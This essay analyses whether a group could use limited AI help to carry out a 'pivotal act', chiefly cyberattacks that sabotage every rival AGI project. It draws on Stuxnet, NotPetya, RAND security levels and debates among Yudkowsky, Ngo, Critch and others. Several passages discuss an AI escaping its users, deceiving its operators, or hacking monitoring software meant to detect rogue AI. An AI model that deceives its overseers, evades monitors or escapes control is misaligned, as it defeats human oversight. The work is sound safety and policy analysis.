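Yudkowsky rejected both acts. He didn't believe countries would agree to monitoring strict enough to work, and he noted that the AI would contribute little to it, so people could already try it if it were possible. He asked them not to, because he expected it to backfire. He thought that producing evidence compelling enough to change world leaders' minds would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considered close to the worst ability anyone could try to align.

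In *AGI Ruin* he turned this pattern into a general claim. A weak pivotal act would have to use an AI that is safe because it is weak, stop every other AGI from destroying the world, and be something people can't already do. He wrote that no such act exists and that there is no reason for one to exist. The developers the act must stop don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them, so beating them requires an AI that can work out things its users couldn't.

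### The window

His claim is easier to examine as a condition. Let *P* be what people can do now without AI, *A* what the act requires, and *T* what people can do with the strongest AI help they can trust. A weak pivotal act exists only if, for at least one pivotal act,

*P* < *A* ≤ *T*.

If *A* is no greater than *P*, people could carry out the act today without AI. If *A* is greater than *T*, they would need an AI they can't trust. Yudkowsky claims that every pivotal act falls into the second group.

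Suppose a pivotal act requires 300 years of specialist work, and its planners have one year before a rival finishes a dangerous AI. All the numbers in this example are invented. The planners' fifty specialists can do only fifty years of work in that time, so they can't succeed without AI. If the strongest AI they can trust makes each specialist eight times as productive, the group can do 400 years of work, which is enough to complete the act in time.

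Now suppose that the strongest trustworthy AI makes them only three times as productive. They can do 150 years of work, half of what they need. A more powerful AI might multiply their output by ten, but they have no good reason to trust it. No AI is then both powerful enough for this act and trustworthy. If the rival needs two years, however, the weaker AI is enough, because the group can do 300 years of work with it.

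So the answer can change without any change in how dangerous AI is. Alignment research and better evidence about which systems can be trusted both raise *T*. More rivals raise *A*, as does stronger computer security if the act depends on getting into their systems.

*A* also rises the longer the act has to work. In their later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of 44 in seven years. If that continued, a ban that began by stopping projects with 44,000 chips would have to stop projects with 1,000 chips seven years later. Yudkowsky accepted that great powers might keep control for those seven years if AGI were much more like nuclear weapons, with clearly marked dangers and no extra profit from making it more powerful. He thought that after a big enough advance in algorithms, they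 would have to lock down individual GPUs.

The example treats capability as an amount of work, which probably favours the proposal for limited help. Three hundred years of routine work may not produce an idea that nobody in the group can have. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this too. Yudkowsky could imagine a shallow system doing science by thinking ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would have surprised him. He was fairly sure that GPT-4 wouldn't write correct scientific papers and thought GPT-5 probably wouldn't either. Ngo predicted that AI would be able to do maths without deep thought, as it had played Go, and Yudkowsky agreed that maths was probably shallower than science.

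### An argument or a search that found nothing

Yudkowsky argued that people can't stop their rivals unaided, so the AI has to contribute something they lack. If it contributes a plan they couldn't have thought of, they can't foresee everything the plan will do, so they have to trust the AI. He thought an AI whose plans they could fully understand would be too weak to help.

This works best for a single brilliant plan, and less well when people lack time or staff. A group may understand every step of an operation but be unable to do enough of them before the deadline, as in the example. People can also check some things that they couldn't have found. Anyone with a computer can check that two large primes multiply to a given 200-digit number, though hardly anyone could find those primes from the number. Yudkowsky's acceptance of the theorem prover depends on the same fact. In 2022 he denied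 that any output people could check would be enough to save the world, but his denial mostly restates the claim for small, checkable contributions instead of supporting it.

The rest is a report that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. How strong this evidence is depends on whether they would have announced one. Suppose someone starts out giving even odds that such an act exists. If a real example had a 90% chance of coming up in public discussion, hearing of none should lower their estimate to about 9%. If the chance was only 40%, because people with a workable idea would keep it to themselves, the estimate should fall only to about 38%. These numbers are also invented, but the second case is plausible, because the acts in question are often illegal or dangerous to describe and Yudkowsky himself was withholding one.

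Ngo used the history of nuclear weapons to explain why he distrusted failed searches for a solution. If someone in the 1930s had predicted that anybody would be able to build a nuclear weapon in their back yard thirty years after the first one, Ngo said, he couldn't have given a convincing reply. Enriching uranium turned out to be difficult, which gave governments something to control. Ngo expected people to find similar points of control once they knew more about how AGI works. Yudkowsky answered that complicated things aren't necessarily easier to control, but he thought there might be a case for controlling AI chips if few enough companies make them.

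Bensinger and colleagues include Soares's summaries of where he thought Yudkowsky and Ngo stood. In Soares's summary, Yudkowsky found it telling that every concrete plan strong enough to save the world came close to needing a frightening AI. Soares had Ngo reply that such plans are based on AGI arriving in a world with today's politics, and that the future tends to turn out in unexpected ways. He then had Yudkowsky object that the surprises people bring up always seem to be pleasant, like governments starting to cooperate. That objection is reasonable, but it only shows that nobody should count on good luck. Anyone who claims that no weak pivotal act exists also has to rule out the lucky cases.

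Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated Yudkowsky in the same series, described one such case. Developers train AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge and keep making them more capable, with no special precautions. The AIs happen to look only for good arguments and never for ways to take control of the judge. They become able to solve alignment, or to help set up a stable system of regulation, before a more dangerous kind of search develops. Shah wasn't recommending this approach, and he put the chance of disaster in his own story at 30 to 50%, an estimate he called unstable. But he couldn't see what Yudkowsky knew that let him call the story impossible.

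One commenter replied that people already search in this moderate way and can't do either of those things, so an AI that could do them must be searching harder. Shah agreed only that one person reasoning at a human level isn't enough. That leaves open what thousands of copies of a human-level AI, or a few hundred people with good tools, could do.

After the later conversation, Soares said that Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would quickly become dangerous as it became general, and about how easily people could end the period of acute risk with politics or unthreatening AI alone. They had compared AI with nuclear and biological weapons and discussed controlling chips, but Ngo ended by saying that he still had to work out concrete plans for governing AI and expected this to take a long time. The claim that no weak pivotal act exists depends on both points of disagreement. Someone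 could accept everything Yudkowsky said about red and blue cars and still think that he had set *A* too high.

In his later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky also made a remark that helps the case for limited assistance. He was explaining why he expected AI to have little effect on the economy before AGI. He thought that until then, AI would let people go slightly beyond what they already do by supplying a single ability they lack or have only in a much weaker form, but would not let them do whole new things that need many different superhuman abilities. A group that hoped to act through computer networks would need one such ability to be enough.

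## 2022 to 2024: the proposal to act through cyberattack, and why it depends on security

In 2022, commenters on an AI safety forum discussed what a laboratory should conclude if its AI could destroy every competing project. One thought an ability that impressive would mean AI was about to advance very fast. Another didn't see it as a sign of especially fast progress, because the AI might only have spent a month finding a few flaws in widely used software and building something like Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges in about 2009.

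This was an aside, but it described a pivotal act that needed far less power than Yudkowsky's chip-melting machines. Human specialists also look for software flaws and often find them, but in the comment the AI still did all the work.

In July 2024, *Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?* described a pivotal act that would not require a powerful AI. Its example was a sophisticated virus that would spread and disable all GPUs worldwide but couldn't create anything worse, such as a biological weapon. The post asked why people in AI safety so rarely discuss easier acts like this. It received little discussion itself, and LessWrong lists it with two points and four comments.

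The post's safety argument is about the virus, a fixed program that can't invent weapons. But an AI that helps people write the virus may be able to do much more than the virus can. Even the virus would be safe only in a narrow sense, because GPUs also help run weather forecasts, medical scanners and ordinary home computers.

### The engineering reply

In reply to the 2022 aside, a commenter who had worked on hardware and software systems argued that the act has to stop every rival, because any survivor can still build the dangerous AI. Hackers do break into large companies, but those who want money can choose companies with careless security, while someone attempting a pivotal act also has to break into the careful ones.

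AI projects don't all use the same equipment and software. Some modify public software privately, and some isolate their networks. The commenter thought an attacker might need hundreds of different security flaws and would have to exploit them all at about the same time, because the first victims would warn the others.

The victims would then start to recover. Many companies keep copies of their data off the network because of ransomware (criminal programs that lock up data until the owner pays), so deleting their data would achieve little. Physical damage is harder to cause, because a chip has no moving parts, unlike a centrifuge, which can spin fast enough to tear itself apart. The nearest example the commenter could think of was a video game that reportedly ruined some expensive graphics cards, but the cause turned out to be a hardware fault in fewer than 1% of one company's cards. Companies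 also keep spare machines in storage, where no virus can reach them.

This is a strong reply to the 2024 post's scenario, in which all GPUs fail. It is weaker against a smaller operation, because a project could lose months of work without losing all its chips or data.

The commenter also estimated that thinking of a solution takes less than 1% of the effort in an engineering project. Engineers spend the rest building it, finding out why it doesn't work and fixing it. If the same is true of a cyber operation, an AI that only supplies ideas would make its users about 1% faster. In the earlier example, fifty specialists had one year to do 300 years of work, so each had to become six times as productive. Even if the AI did its share instantly, it would have to do five-sixths of the work, which is a lot for a "limited" assistant. But the commenter was thinking mainly of factories and machines,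 and people can usually build and test software much faster.

### What Stuxnet achieved

The commenter's main evidence was Stuxnet, which destroyed only about 10% of Iran's centrifuges even though its makers had a single kind of target, knew it in detail, and apparently had two states behind them. Most accounts hold the United States and Israel responsible, although neither government has admitted it. In a chapter of *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, Chris Morton describes Stuxnet as the centrepiece of a covert American campaign against Iran, code-named Olympic Games.

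Published analyses support the figure of 10%. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used reports by international nuclear inspectors to show that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, about 11.5% of the 8,692 the plant had held at its peak. Officials told the researchers that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year, and Iran had designed the plant so that its staff could replace broken machines quickly. Stuxnet therefore broke about as many centrifuges as the plant might have lost in an ordinary year.

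In 2010 the researchers called Stuxnet only a reasonable explanation for the losses, because they couldn't confirm that the plant used the equipment the program was designed to attack. A year later their organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), stated that Stuxnet had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges and that Iran had turned off many more.

How long it delayed Iran depends on what one measures. In the worst-affected part of the plant, the number of cascades (groups of 164 linked centrifuges) enriching uranium fell from twelve in June 2009 to six that November, and six of the eighteen cascades there were still out of use in August 2010. But the whole plant produced enriched uranium significantly faster in the months when the centrifuges disappeared, and it kept up the higher rate afterwards. Albright and colleagues warned that this increase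 could hide a loss, since the plant was still producing far less than its designers intended.

Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) summarises a press report that hundreds of new machines arrived to replace the broken ones, although international sanctions banned Iran from buying nuclear equipment. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), the institute considered the attack's effect significant, but Iran had continued to stockpile enriched uranium. So Stuxnet slowed the plant's growth without slowing the growth of the stockpile, which mattered more to anyone worried about a bomb.

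The damage looks more serious when compared with Iran's reserves. Iran Times quotes the institute's estimate that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had already installed about 9,000, and about 1,000 more had broken in routine use, which left enough material for 2,000 to 5,000. Stuxnet used up between a fifth and a half of that.

AI companies could have a similar problem if every large one lost most of its machines in the same week. A company could replace a few broken machines from its own stock, but after losses this large they would all be waiting for new chips from the same factories. The 2022 commenter, while arguing against a different scheme, mentioned that a chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make and that some components took a year or more to arrive during the shortage at the time.

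The 2010 versions of Stuxnet also spread well beyond their targets, reaching more than 100,000 machines inside and outside Iran. An earlier version had spread much more selectively and escaped notice. Albright and colleagues worried that hostile countries would now feel justified in attacking American facilities, perhaps with a modified copy of Stuxnet. A group attempting a pivotal act would have to reach projects all over the world, including some it might not know about. The more widely its program spread, the sooner somebody would probably notice it.

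In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay, a researcher at the University of California, used Stuxnet to argue against the popular idea that the internet favours weaker attackers. He concluded that cyber weapons are so complicated to make that they slightly increase the power of strong actors over weak ones. He also thought defence was more feasible than most people assumed. A small group that wanted to stop all AI development would be a weak actor in his sense.

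His conclusion may not hold if AI can supply the expertise that used to require a state. It also depends heavily on one case, and investigators may have missed others. The podcast episode *A 2005 Malware Find That Rewrites Cyber Warfare History*, from What's Up with Tech?, discusses a malicious program from 2005 that seems to have been made for sabotage and may be older than Stuxnet. If sabotage can go unrecognised for that long, the best-known operations may not be the most successful.

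Stuxnet did little harm to most of the computers it reached, because it damaged only particular equipment. NotPetya, a malicious program released in Ukraine in June 2017, made whole networks of computers unusable and spread within hours to companies around the world. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that it had cost the drug company Merck about $870 million, and that a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took about ten days. A power cut in Ghana helped, because it had disconnected a machine that held the only surviving copy of some essential data. NotPetya wasn't meant to delay AI research, but it shows that an attack can do enormous damage to bystanders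 and still set a well-resourced company back only briefly.

### RAND's five levels

States made both programs. How much AI help a smaller group would need depends on how well AI companies protect themselves. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) proposed five levels of security. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

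| Level | Attacker the company can probably keep out | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders | Ten experienced specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations on ordinary operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
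| 5 | The most capable states on their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024, the researchers thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

One more level of security can greatly increase the AI help an attacker needs. A company at level 3 can't count on keeping out the attacker in the fourth row, who can draw on 100 years of specialist work. Fifty specialists could do half of that in one year, so an AI that doubled their productivity would be enough. To get past level 4, they would have to match the attacker in the fifth row. If that attacker's operation took 1,000 people three years, or 3,000 years of work, the AI would have to make the fifty specialists sixty times as productive.

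This comparison is crude and probably favours the specialists. States have legal protection, spies and equipment built up over decades, and a private group could not replace all of that with extra work. The comparison also covers only one company, while a pivotal act may require attacks on many.

RAND's levels also describe protection against theft, not sabotage. A thief has to get a large file out of the building or the network, which a saboteur doesn't need to do. Backups help a company recover from sabotage, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. A company could therefore rate well on RAND's scale and still recover slowly from an attack, or rate poorly and recover quickly.

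### How security moves the window

The weaker the security, the less help people need from an AI to break in, and at some point they may not need any. But weak security also helps attackers who don't want to stop dangerous AI. A criminal group or a government could steal the weights of a leading model and start a project it couldn't have built by itself. The people attempting the pivotal act would then have one more project to stop, and they might not know it existed. A government could also sabotage its rivals to help its own developers get ahead.

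Strong security at the laboratories keeps thieves out, but it also means that a cyberattack against them would need more help from AI. This is dangerous because, as a reader of *AGI Ruin* suggested, an AI that can get past the defences of all the large laboratories can probably get past those of the people using it. The danger is clearest when the AI carries out the attack itself. An AI that only answers questions has fewer chances to act, but it may still know how to escape.

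Companies would also improve their security after an attack by fixing the flaws the attackers had used, disconnecting more of their machines and looking harder for intruders. An attack that failed or only partly succeeded could therefore make a second attack on the remaining projects much more difficult.

Defenders can use AI as well. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026, it gave about fifty companies early access so they could look for flaws in their own systems. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argued that fifty companies couldn't replace the expertise of the whole research community, and that more academics and specialists should have access. It warned that attackers who know a specialised field, such as medical devices or industrial control systems, could use Mythos to examine systems that Anthropic's own engineers don't know enough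 to check.

Limited assistance might work that way, with a person contributing specialist knowledge and the AI contributing the reasoning. The same applies to defenders, who usually know their own systems better than outsiders do. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos could exploit poorly secured systems, but left tests against hardened and actively defended ones for later.

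Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on timing. Suppose an attacker finds a flaw and needs a year to prepare. If defenders have a 5% chance of finding and fixing the flaw each month, it has about a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of surviving the year. If AI raises the defenders' monthly chance to 15%, the flaw's chance of surviving the year falls to 14%. But if AI also lets the attacker prepare in two months, the flaw has a 72% chance of lasting long enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why judging whether an attack has become easier requires knowing the defenders' gains as well as the attacker's.

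Some flaws last much longer than a year. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used an AI programming tool to find several serious flaws in Linux, one of the most widely used pieces of software in the world. Nobody had noticed one of them for 23 years. A defender found this flaw, but it would also have been valuable to an attacker because it might affect many organisations at once.

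### Reaching every project

Suppose there are ten AI projects and an operation has a 90% chance of reaching each one. If the chances are independent, the operation reaches all ten with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If an attack has an independent 90% chance of reaching each of ten projects, it reaches nine on average but misses at least one about two times in three. It would need a 99% chance of reaching each project to have a 90% chance of reaching all ten.

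Now suppose that all ten projects use software with the same flaw, and that an operation exploiting it has a 90% chance of reaching all ten and a 10% chance of reaching none. The average number reached is still nine, but the chance of reaching all ten is more than two and a half times as high.

Of the two commenters in 2022, the first imagined a few flaws in software that everyone uses, while the second imagined hundreds of different flaws. Real AI projects share a lot of software, but a common flaw is enough only if nothing else protects them. If the operation must also get past a separate obstacle at each of ten projects, with a 98% chance of success at each, its probability of reaching all ten falls from 90% to about 74%. Relying on one flaw is also risky for the attacker, because a single patch could protect everyone.

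### Delaying a project

How long a break-in delays a project, if at all, depends on how much of the project stops and for how long. If a project's progress depends only on how many machines it has, losing 11.5% of them for six months sets it back about three weeks, and losing all of them for two months sets it back two months. A project that loses only its data may have to spend time restoring its last backup and then repeat the work done since.

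A shared flaw is much less useful if projects can recover quickly. Suppose the operation has a 90% chance of reaching all ten projects, but each project has an independent 30% chance of recovering quickly. The chance that all ten suffer a long delay is 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%. If the operation instead has an independent 90% chance of reaching each project, the chance falls to about 1%.

The operation can still gain time without delaying all of them, though, if the projects it misses are far behind. Suppose three projects would build dangerous AI in two, three and five years, and the operation delays each project it reaches by four years.

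| Projects delayed | New finishing times | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6, 7 and 9 years | 4 years |
| All but the slowest | 6, 7 and 5 years | 3 years |
| All but the fastest | 2, 7 and 9 years | None |

The 2022 commenter's demand that the act reach 100% of adversaries was therefore too strict for this purpose. In the example, an operation that misses the slowest project loses one year, but one that misses the fastest is useless. The fastest project probably has the most money and the best security, so the operation may be most likely to miss it. A slower project that escaped could also speed up, for example by hiring engineers whose companies had stopped work.

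A delay of four years is much longer than anything Stuxnet or NotPetya is known to have caused.

### From delay to prevention

The goal in the 2024 post was to "halt or significantly delay" superhuman AI, but halting it is a much bigger task than delaying it. In the 2022 discussion, one participant pointed out that even melting all GPUs wouldn't be a pivotal act unless something also stopped people from making new ones. Another expected governments to rebuild the chip factories and carry on as before, while becoming even more hostile to each other.

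The attackers could try to repeat the operation whenever the projects recovered. If each operation delayed the projects by one year and had a 90% chance of success, the attackers would have a 35% chance of causing a ten-year delay. A constant 90% is too optimistic, because the projects would learn from each attack. If the chance of success started at 90% and fell by ten percentage points each time, the attackers would have a 15% chance of causing a five-year delay. They would also have to stay free and organised while governments in several countries looked for them.

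*Shutting down all competing AI projects*, a forum post from 2024, argues that even permanently removing outside competition might not gain much time. It imagines a limited AI that uploads a group of people and gives them as long as they want to design a powerful successor. The group repeatedly improve their own minds, and the newest members discover that the last improvement has changed their values. They know they will lose their vote if the others find out, so they persuade the group to launch the successor before anyone has properly checked its goals.

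The post also gives a less exotic example, in which ordinary people control the limited AI and need a two-thirds majority to launch its successor. One faction has enough votes but is slowly losing them, so it launches the successor before it loses the majority. Some of the people behind a cyber operation might feel similar pressure to use an untested AI at once, because they expected their rivals to recover or the police to arrest them.

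## 2022 to 2024: objections to one group acting alone

Even if a small group could stop every other AI project, its attempt might leave everyone worse off. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a group does harm as soon as it starts planning such an act, perhaps years before it attacks anything. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first laboratory with a safe AGI should shut down all the others by force. Others had said so jokingly, though he couldn't always tell if they meant it. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to agree.

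Critch defined force as anything that violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. His examples were breaking into rivals' computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get the rivals shut down, and threatening them until they stopped. This definition covers the proposed cyber operation, although Critch assumed that an AGI would carry out such an act.

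### The harm done by planning

Critch first argued that the project would need to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. He expected them to get on badly with other institutions, which would then stop cooperating. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well, and they might mistake a new colleague with ordinary doubts for someone about to betray the plan. If the team obtained a powerful technology, its members would want to use it before their rivals could stop them, which would make them more likely to act rashly.

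Critch also expected rival laboratories to learn of the plan, because people change jobs. They would fear for their property and even their own safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and hurt someone. They would also race harder, each hoping to keep some control over the future and to follow its own ideas about safety. In a second post that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he added that a chief executive would have reason to fear employees who were prepared to attack other companies for the greater good. Such an employee might one day slip out with a memory stick and use an AGI against their own company.

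These are all predictions, and Critch gave no examples of them coming true. They also apply better to an AI laboratory than to a small group outside the industry, because rivals would not race against a group they had never heard of. His warning that the AGI might be deceiving its operators is also much weaker if the AI only answers questions. But the hiring problem would be at least as bad for a small group, and if the police uncovered one such group, every laboratory would have reason to suspect there were more.

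A later commenter on the same forum thought that general acceptance of pivotal acts would make the race worse, because each laboratory would expect only one winner and wouldn't trust that winner to do nothing beyond the act. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if most developers accepted the idea, they might be fairly content for any of the others to win, and would race mainly against people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

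### Sharing out the work

Critch accepted most of the argument for pivotal acts. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group with a safe AGI left other projects running, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. But he didn't agree that the first group therefore has to destroy the others' hardware.

He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. The company doesn't have to do all the work alone at the last minute, or make all the decisions.

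He even wanted humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. He suggested non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics, because they would do less collateral damage than explosives. He objected only to AGI companies planning to build the devices themselves.

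The June post calls the alternative a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each bring about part of the change. Critch's example was an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and various states installed them on their own territory.

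He thought a process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because no single group would keep alarming everyone else and nobody would have to recruit people who think like villains. He didn't predict that it would succeed, and he left open whether this immune system would be enough.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure the authority would stay friendly. Another commenter suspected that the pulse emitters would actually be missiles with small warheads, and wondered what would happen after a false alarm, or if the suspected AI was in China or Russia. A third doubted that the system could be secure, because recognising a rogue AI would require complicated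 software that somebody keeps updating, and a clever enough AI might hack that software to prevent an alarm.

These are good objections to the immune system, and Critch's two posts don't answer them. But the difference he cared about remains. A state that installs emitters at home has agreed to them and can remove them if its neighbour's emitters misfire. Force is then needed only against those who refuse, whereas a unilateral attack uses it against everyone.

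### Whether joint action has a chance

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was the most persistent critic of the April post. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations, but they still hadn't banned it. Wentworth considered this a much easier case than AI, because people know what a plague looks like and nobody has a giant economic incentive to do the research.

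Governments have done a little more than his comment suggests, though far less than a worldwide ban. The United States paused funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017, and a presidential order again halted federal funding for the dangerous kinds in May 2025. What has happened with AI so far also supports Wentworth's view. Companies revealed surprising capabilities in 2026, as Critch had expected, but by early December the industry's calls for oversight had produced no new laws.

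One commenter thought governments might respond differently to AI than to gain-of-function research, because a convincing demonstration that AI could overthrow a government would threaten states directly. Another replied that dangerous viruses threaten states too, since COVID-19 had put both the United States and China under great strain. A third saw some value in campaigning for a gain-of-function ban as practice. This commenter argued that a clumsy attempt to regulate AI could turn the industry against all regulation or make the issue partisan, and that campaigners' early mistakes would do less harm elsewhere.

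Wentworth mainly objected that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the problems with acting together. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act as if nothing led up to it, and was ignoring the fear and panic that preparing for it would cause. Wentworth agreed that preparing would cause some fear and panic. He still thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude" (at least a hundred times), but he gave no calculation.

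A simple one shows what they disagreed about. Let *j* be the chance that joint action succeeds if nobody plans to act alone, and *k* the lower chance that it succeeds if one group does and frightens the others. Let *p* be the chance that this group's own act works. Planning to act alone improves the overall odds only if

*p* + (1 − *p*)*k* > *j*, which is the same as *p* > (*j* − *k*) / (1 − *k*).

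Suppose joint action has a 20% chance of success, and fear of a unilateral act would lower it to 12%. The group then needs a better than 9% chance of success to justify acting alone. If joint action has only a 2% chance, and fear would lower it to 1%, the group needs only about a 1% chance. So someone who has almost no hope that governments will act together can accept everything Critch wrote about fear and racing and still favour acting alone. The calculation leaves out the damage from a failed attack, which would raise the required chance of success in both cases.

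Pessimism about governments also motivated most of the objections on another forum where Critch had posted *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. One reader remarked that "humanity should do X" isn't a plan. Telling people that stopping AI is a job for the United Nations doesn't help them if they can't convince it to act.

Another reader suggested that technical and political ability can partly substitute for each other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no allies, and a ruler of the whole world would need no AI, but realistic plans need some of both. Critch liked this idea. It counts against the proposal to use cyber operations with limited AI help, because the people carrying them out would have much less technical ability than a laboratory with an AGI. They would need more political support than the laboratory, and they would lose most of what they had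 by attacking other people's property.

Critch had called a pivotal process safer, and a long reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* questions what "safer" means. Early in the pandemic, American regulators held back COVID-19 tests, which reduced the harm that faulty tests could cause, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may reduce its own chance of causing a disaster without reducing the overall chance of one.

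The commenter expected somebody's AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless an act or a process stopped it. Careful projects would already be slower than careless ones, so delaying them further could be fatal. The commenter also asked for open and detailed debate about pivotal acts, arguing that people who have thought about a plan for decades are less likely to cause a disaster than people who rush into one. This is compatible with Critch's worry about intentions, since people can study an act without meaning to carry it out, though outsiders may not be able to tell whether they mean to.

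### A well-meaning group that finds itself able to act

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, took a position between the two. He agreed that it might be a bad idea to found an organisation to carry out a pivotal act. But he thought that if a well-meaning group happened to find that its AI could destroy all competing projects, the group should perhaps go ahead. By then it would know that others were probably close behind, and that regulation had failed to stop even its own project.

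Alexander didn't think a norm like this would speed up the race. People who want power will take it with or without the norm, so only those who care about humanity's future would follow the norm. They wouldn't need to race each other if each was happy for any of the others to succeed.

His main worry was that a group might act before it was sure its own AI was aligned. He considered this an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, in which the group weighs the risk of acting now against the risk that someone else builds an unsafe AI while the group waits. He asked whether there was any reason to think groups would be systematically biased in this calculation.

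In the same discussion, Wentworth imagined a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. Getting official approval would take at least ten years, and reaching most of the world's population might take several decades, while other viruses went on killing people. He thought that anyone who had such a virus should obviously release it. His example assumes that the virus works as described. In practice, somebody has to judge whether it does, and several laboratories might each believe that their own virus works.

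### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg had already given one answer to Alexander's question in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They argued that the outcome can be biased even if none of the groups is biased.

Suppose several well-meaning actors can each do something that affects everyone, and each slightly misjudges how much good it would do. It happens if even one of them goes ahead. That actor will tend to be the one with the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high. In one of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everybody knows.

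Suppose ten groups could each carry out a pivotal act that would do more harm than good. If each group is careful and has only a 5% chance, independent of the others, of wrongly judging the act to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 40%, as with the ten AI developers in the earlier example.

To bring the 40% chance back down to 5%, each group would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 0.5%. The real figure might be lower than 40%, because groups that read the same evidence will often make the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would be 5% however many groups there were.

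The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more groups become able to act. Perhaps only one or two laboratories could carry out an act that needs an AGI. If limited AI help were enough, dozens of groups might have the necessary skills, and with fifty of them the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 92%. So if a pivotal act became easy enough for a small group to carry out, the group would have more reason to distrust its own judgement.

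Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position follow the decision that the whole group of potential actors would make. They could discuss it, or each could defer to the majority. An actor can also treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. If nine capable groups have considered the same act and held back, a tenth that wants to go ahead has probably overlooked something.

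Even one second opinion makes a large difference in the example. If two of the ten groups must independently judge the act to be good before anyone acts, the chance of a mistaken attack falls from 40% to about 9%. If three have to agree, it falls to about 1%. Requiring agreement also makes good acts less likely to happen, but this drawback seems small by comparison. If the act really would do good and each group has a 30% chance of recognising this, the chance that somebody acts is 97% when one group is enough and 85% when two have to agree.

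But people planning a serious crime can hardly ask nine other groups what they think of it, or publish their reasoning for strangers to criticise. They may not even know who the other groups are, or whether any of them considered the same act and decided against it.

Joint action has the opposite weakness. If ten governments all have to agree to a good proposal, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. This is a reason to design a pivotal process that can go ahead without unanimous agreement.

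### What happens afterwards

A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* wrote that they had never understood what the successful team was supposed to do the next day. The commenter argued that every government would consider the team an enemy and would destroy it unless it could defend itself. To survive and to stop governments from rebuilding, the team would need an AI that could defeat all the world's armed forces. The team would probably also have to become the government, or take control of the existing ones, to keep society from collapsing.

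The commenter added that an AI that could safely do all this would hardly be easier to align than a fully general one, and that convincing governments to act might be no harder.

Wentworth replied that a pivotal act doesn't have to anger governments. An AGI might change people's minds with propaganda, or release machines that destroy GPUs, do little else and are very hard to get rid of. He offered these only as examples of other kinds of act. The commenter answered that AI propaganda on that scale amounts to taking over the government, and that people would soon design chips the machines didn't recognise as GPUs. The commenter added that MIRI might have a workable secret plan, but that outsiders also had to consider that it might be fooling itself.

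In another discussion, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government to back the team. The reader thought that without such backing, the nearest authorities would arrest the team and take its AGI for their own use. The reader also thought a small country's support might not be enough, because larger countries would be tempted to seize the AGI, and the small country would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for having destroyed so much of other people's property.

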